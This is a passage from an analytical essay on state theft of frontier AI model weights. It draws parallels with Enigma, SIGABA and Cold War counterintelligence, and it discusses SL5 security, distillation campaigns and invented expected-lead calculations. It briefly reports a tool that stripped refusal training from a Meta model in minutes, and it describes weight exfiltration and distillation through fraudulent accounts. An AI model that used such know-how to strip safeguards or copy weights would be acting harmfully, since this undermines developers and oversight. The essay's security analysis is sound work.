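Many of these explanations described something real. Radar did help to sink U-boats, Howard did sell secrets, and OPM did expel an intruder. An AI developer whose rival suddenly improves will also have plausible innocent explanations. But every owner in the table was wrong, so the table can't show how often such explanations are right.

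### The case for the comparison

A thief who copies model weights leaves the originals in place, as Walker did when he photographed the navy's keys. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (Tschirhart and Stockton, 2025) compares a possible government AI project with wartime Los Alamos. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do nearly all human mental work.) Tschirhart and Stockton point out that a person with unthrottled access could easily copy even a file of several terabytes.

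Fuchs, Walker and Ames all had permission to see what they stole, and AI developers also have to trust some of their staff. The NSA tightened its rules after Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked its documents in 2013. Anne Neuberger, then its chief risk officer, told AI Frontiers that the agency began requiring two people to approve risky actions and watched its staff for unusual behavior. If an agency that specializes in secrets trusted its insiders too much, a young technology company could easily do the same.

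Defenders have also underestimated how hard an opponent would try. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicts that AI will become "the #1 priority of every intelligence agency in the world". Security that stops today's attempts might then fail against a much larger effort. The essay also calls the theft of Google's AI files "probably just the tip of the iceberg", but this is a guess, because one detected theft is little evidence of how many went undetected.

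A state that stole a model's weights would want to keep the theft secret, and it could use the model to write software or analyze intelligence in a closed data center without the owner seeing any result. The British, by contrast, had to send ships and aircraft to act on Enigma messages, which gave the Germans something to investigate.

In *The AI in APT*, Sarah A (2026) describes a German general in 1941 who issues orders without knowing that the British can read them. (An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a patient and usually state-backed group of hackers.) She calls model safety "our Enigma: the wrong layer, defended with total confidence". By safety she means the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. In May 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that a free tool had removed this protection from a Meta model in under ten minutes. A thief could do the same to stolen weights,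 so she argues that developers should worry more about losing them.

That test used weights that Meta had given away, so it is good evidence of what a thief could do with a stolen model, but not of whether anyone has stolen one. The phrase "total confidence" describes the Germans better than today's developers, at least one of which openly says that states could defeat its security.

### Whether "state-proof" security is possible

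A dispute on the forum LessWrong began with a comment on *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do?*. The commenter wanted "state proof security (SL5)" for weights by the time AI makes AI research ten times as productive, and thought developers were not on track to achieve it. Another participant, who had worked in formal security, replied that no such security exists.

The two commenters disagreed partly because they had different scales of attack in mind. The first commenter's target was an 80 to 90% chance that one of China's top cyber operations would fail to steal the weights within two years. The second had at first imagined an effort on the scale of China's most important national goals. After they cleared this up, the second commenter still thought the target was unrealistic for a file that is in use.

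Calling that target "state-proof" is misleading, because a developer that met it would still face a 10 to 20% chance of theft within two years, or roughly 5 to 11% a year.

The second participant also argued from experience that organizations ask for a high level of security, reject the measures it requires, and then treat a weaker substitute as equivalent. A possible parallel is the navy custodian who used the keys' tamper-proof packaging for fish bait. But the measures may be less burdensome than this suggests. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's report, told AI Frontiers that most of a developer's staff don't need to read the full weights, so only small groups would have to work under SL5 rules.

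Nevo agrees with the skeptic on one point. He said there is no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and know that nobody can extract its weights, whereas cryptographers have tested their methods for decades. No public evidence can settle the dispute, because no developer is known to have reached SL5. But states have not always managed to steal the secrets they wanted most, which weakens the skeptic's position.

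### Secrets that held

The ten cases are a selected sample, because writers are drawn to spectacular failures more than to ciphers that worked. Ten failures would be half of 20 comparable secrets but only 1% of 1,000, and nobody has a full count. The sample also leaves out compromises that no one has discovered. Until 2001, most historians would have listed America's diplomatic messages of 1941 among the secrets that held.

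The best-documented success is SIGABA, the American cipher machine for high-level messages. *The SIGABA / ECM II Cipher Machine* (Mucklow, 2015) traces it to William Friedman's attack on an earlier American machine. Friedman broke that machine because its rotors advanced in a regular pattern, and he decided to control the movement with punched paper tape. In 1934 his assistant Frank Rowlett had the tedious job of making the tapes. Rowlett realized that a second set of rotors could produce the irregular movement, but Friedman refused for months to hear him out, until Rowlett threatened to go over his head.

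The finished SIGABA machine had five rotors that enciphered the message and ten that controlled when those five moved. Enigma's right-hand rotor moved one place with every key press. The Americans also changed SIGABA's rotors periodically and kept a spare set in case the enemy captured one, whereas the Germans never rewired Enigma's.

The Americans still worried that they were making the Germans' mistake, so they looked for signs of a leak in enemy messages and questioned prisoners. They found that the Germans had read some weaker American ciphers but saw no sign of success against SIGABA. This is more reassuring than finding nothing with an untested method, because the same search had caught other leaks. German records later supported the conclusion. The German army's codebreakers began studying what was probably SIGABA traffic in March 1944 and gave up that September, calling the work "unprofitable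 at this time".

Some secrets may hold partly because nobody attacks them seriously. Mucklow reports that the Germans made no headway against Britain's Typex, but Erich Hüttenhain told his captors that the Germans had not tried very hard, because Typex resembled Enigma and they believed Enigma could not be solved. Typex's record also casts doubt on the claim in NSA's *SIGABA/ECM* (2021) that SIGABA was the only machine system of the war that no enemy broke. Crypto Museum says more cautiously that SIGABA was never broken "as far as we know". The German and Japanese records do not show whether the Soviets ever tried to break it.

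The Allies also hid Ultra from the Germans until 1974, although thousands of people knew about it. But John Cairncross, a Soviet agent, worked at Bletchley Park during the war and passed decrypts to Moscow. So even the most famous secret that held was compromised without detection, although the Soviet Union was an ally at the time.

The Allies had to keep their plans for the D-Day landings in June 1944 secret for only a limited time, and they could check whether they were succeeding. Royden (2011), in *James J. Angleton, Anatoliy Golitsyn, and the "Monster Plot"*, explains that the British identified nearly all the German agents in Britain and used many of them to send false reports. By reading German messages, the British could see whether the Germans believed them. They used this system to support Fortitude, a deception about where and when the Allies would land.

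SIGABA and the D-Day plans show that a state can protect a secret from another state's best efforts. But in both cases the owner could read some of the enemy's communications. AI developers cannot do this, though their government's intelligence agencies might be able to warn them.

### Taking weights once

A codebreaker has to keep intercepting and solving new messages. The Allies needed each day's Enigma keys, and every attack they based on decrypted messages gave the Germans another chance to become suspicious. A thief needs to copy a model's weights only once, so the owner may have just a few hours or days to notice.

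Stolen weights, however, lose value as developers replace their models. A thief who wants to keep up has to steal again, and each theft adds to the risk of getting caught. If each theft had an independent 10% chance of detection, a thief who stole six models would have only a 53% chance of never being noticed.

The value of a single theft depends on how far behind the thief is. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. If that is right, stealing a newly released model might give a Chinese developer a model it could have built itself about seven months later. The gain would shrink if Chinese developers caught up, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers think China's freely downloadable models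 are narrowing the gap. An unreleased model that greatly speeds up AI research would be worth more, because the thief could use it to build the next model.

The thief also needs computers. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the United States' share of the world's high-end AI computing at about 74% and China's at 14%. China's share is enough to run a stolen model, but perhaps not enough to run as many copies as the model's American owner can. The Soviet Union faced a similar limit, because it still needed plutonium to build a bomb from a stolen design.

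A thief would also learn little from the weights about how the developer trained them, so he would still need skilled researchers to build a better model. Aschenbrenner's essay treats training methods, which he calls algorithmic secrets, as a second asset to protect. The Manhattan Project is a closer parallel for these methods than for weights, because an engineer could remember a training method as Fuchs could remember how an implosion bomb worked.

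### Distillation

A rival can use distillation to copy many of a model's abilities without stealing the weights. The rival sends the model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model has different weights, even if it often gives the same answers, so it is misleading to describe distillation as partly reconstructing the weights, as Tschirhart and Stockton do.

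In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models through millions of exchanges. Their joint advisory calls distillation the core of these companies' strategy and says that it has significantly shortened their development times. The agencies do not say by how much, and Just Security notes that outsiders cannot easily measure the benefit. Some details are also questionable, since the advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release it until September 2025.

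Distillation leaves evidence in the developer's records, because the questions arrive through its service. Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges, made through over 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies. Blocking the companies was harder, because new accounts replaced banned ones within hours. The theft of weights would leave different traces, so a company that is good at spotting distillation might still miss a theft.

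Distillation also makes the signs of theft harder to interpret. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that appeared to compete with one of OpenAI's best at a reported training cost of about $6 million. Observers first wondered whether DeepSeek had found a much more efficient method. American officials later pointed to distillation and smuggled chips. A company that had stolen weights might also have released a surprisingly strong model at a low reported cost.

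Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival has its weights, and the rival's model then suddenly improves. If such a leap would be 90% likely after a theft and 10% likely without one, the developer should raise its estimate to 50%. But if distillation, smuggled chips and good research make the leap 60% likely even without a theft, the estimate should rise only to about 14%. A thief would benefit from this ambiguity, much as the British did when Germany blamed radar for U-boat losses that codebreaking had helped cause.

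### Who is making the mistake

German cipher experts still called Enigma unbreakable after the war, whereas Anthropic says in its own reports that it cannot reliably stop the most capable states from stealing its model weights. The historical owners trusted their secrets too much, but today that mistake may be more common among the people who rely on AI developers, such as officials who assume that their country is a year ahead in AI.

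Officials could easily misread what a developer promises. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had put its ASL-3 protections in place. Greenblatt complained in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* that the company had quietly narrowed the standard about a week earlier, so that it no longer required protection against theft by employees who could use any system that processed the weights. Anthropic considered the change minor, but Greenblatt was not so sure, because outsiders did not know how many employees had such access. An official who heard only that the protections were in place would probably have thought they guarded against more people than they did.

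A developer may admit that a state could steal its weights and still be too confident that none has, and that it would have noticed a theft. The admission makes this confidence harder to justify, because the developer can no longer cite the strength of its defenses and has to rely on its ability to detect a theft.

### What a possible theft does to a lead

Suppose a developer believes it is 12 months ahead of its nearest rival. If the rival had stolen its weights, the real lead would be 3 months. The developer has seen no sign of a theft but thinks there is a 30% chance that one went unnoticed. Its expected lead is:

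0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 3 = 9.3 months

The possibility of theft therefore shortens its lead by an average of 2.7 months. This figure depends heavily on the chance of theft and the lead that would remain afterward.

| Chance of unnoticed theft | Expected lead if none would remain | If 3 months would remain | If 6 months would remain | If 9 months would remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.8 months | 11.1 months | 11.4 months | 11.7 months |
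| 30% | 8.4 months | 9.3 months | 10.2 months | 11.1 months |
| 50% | 6 months | 7.5 months | 9 months | 10.5 months |

A 10% chance of losing the whole lead is a larger expected loss than a 30% chance of losing a quarter of it, so even someone who thinks theft is unlikely should ask how bad it would be.

The average can also mislead, because the real lead is either 12 months or 3. If the developer planned to spend six months testing a dangerous model before its rival could build one, 9.3 months would look like enough, but there would be a 30% chance that the rival built its model before the testing ended. The developer could speed up if it knew about the theft, but if it didn't notice, it would keep planning for a lead it had lost.

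Distillation reduces what a thief can gain. If it had already cut the 12-month lead to 8 months, a theft that left 3 months would remove only 5 more, and a 30% chance of theft would shorten the lead by 1.5 months on average. The lead would be smaller, but less of it would depend on whether the weights were safe.

All these figures are invented, and nobody outside the companies has a good basis for the 30%. The calculation still helps show which disagreements matter. If two people both put the chance at 30%, but one thinks a theft would leave 6 months and the other thinks 9, their results differ by less than a month. Their results would differ more if one put the chance at 10% and the other at 50%.

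### The opposite error

James Angleton, who ran the CIA's counterintelligence staff from 1954 to 1974, suspected Soviet spies almost everywhere. He had some reason to, because Kim Philby, a Soviet agent, had visited the CIA 113 times between 1949 and 1951, often to meet Angleton. Robarge (2009), in *Cunning Passages, Contrived Corridors*, thinks Angleton was justified in presuming that the Soviets had penetrated the CIA too.

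Angleton's mistake was to reason from that presumption as if it were a fact. During the war he had learned how the British used decrypted messages to check whether the Germans believed their false agents. He became convinced that the Soviets were running a similar deception against the West. The Soviets would need some way to see whether it was working, so he concluded that they must have spies inside the CIA.

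Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer who defected in 1961, encouraged this theory. At first he knew of only one Soviet agent in the CIA, code-named "Sasha", and doubted that there was another as senior as a country desk officer. By October 1964 he was accusing five people and suggesting there might be 30 agents. Sasha turned out to be real, but he had stopped working for the CIA in 1961. The FBI dismissed the other accusations.

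According to Time's *Stalking The Red Intruders*, about 40 officers in the CIA's Soviet division came under suspicion, and investigators looked seriously at 14. Some were suspects only because they were of Russian origin or had names beginning with K. One officer had to resign even though the FBI had concluded that he was not Sasha.

Another KGB defector, Yuriy Nosenko, said that the Soviets had no spy in the CIA. Angleton and Golitsyn decided that the KGB had sent him to protect its spies, and the CIA kept him in isolation for more than three years. They also suspected that anyone from the KGB who vouched for him was a fake. They treated both confirmations and denials as support for their theory, so no defector's statement could count against it. Angleton explained away each sign that the CIA was safe, as the German navy had done with each sign that Enigma was broken.

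Royden reports that recruiting Soviet agents became difficult for the agency, and veterans called the effort paralyzed. Angleton even distrusted Dimitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence colonel who was one of the CIA's most productive sources. Robarge gives Angleton some credit, because historians know of no Soviet spy in the CIA in Angleton's time besides Sasha, but judges that he did more harm than good. Opinion at the agency turned sharply against Angleton after he left, which may have made officers slower to suspect one another when Ames began spying about ten years later.

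An AI developer could repeat this mistake by suspecting people because of where they were born. Tschirhart and Stockton cite an estimate that almost half of the top AI researchers come from China. Shutting them out would badly damage the company's research, and a thief could still recruit someone else. Testing access logs and staging thefts would do less harm than suspecting people by nationality, and the results could weaken a theory as well as support it.

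Restrictions on ordinary work also slow research. Leo Szilard blamed compartmentalization for delaying the American atomic bomb by 18 months, though nobody can check his figure. In the lead-time example, suppose stricter rules would cut the chance of theft from 30% to 10%. If they didn't delay the developer's own work, the expected lead would rise from 9.3 months to 11.1. A delay of more than 1.8 months would therefore make the expected lead shorter than it would be without the stricter rules. If Nevo is right that only small groups need the strictest rules, the delay could be much shorter than it was at Los Alamos, where the army fenced in the whole town.
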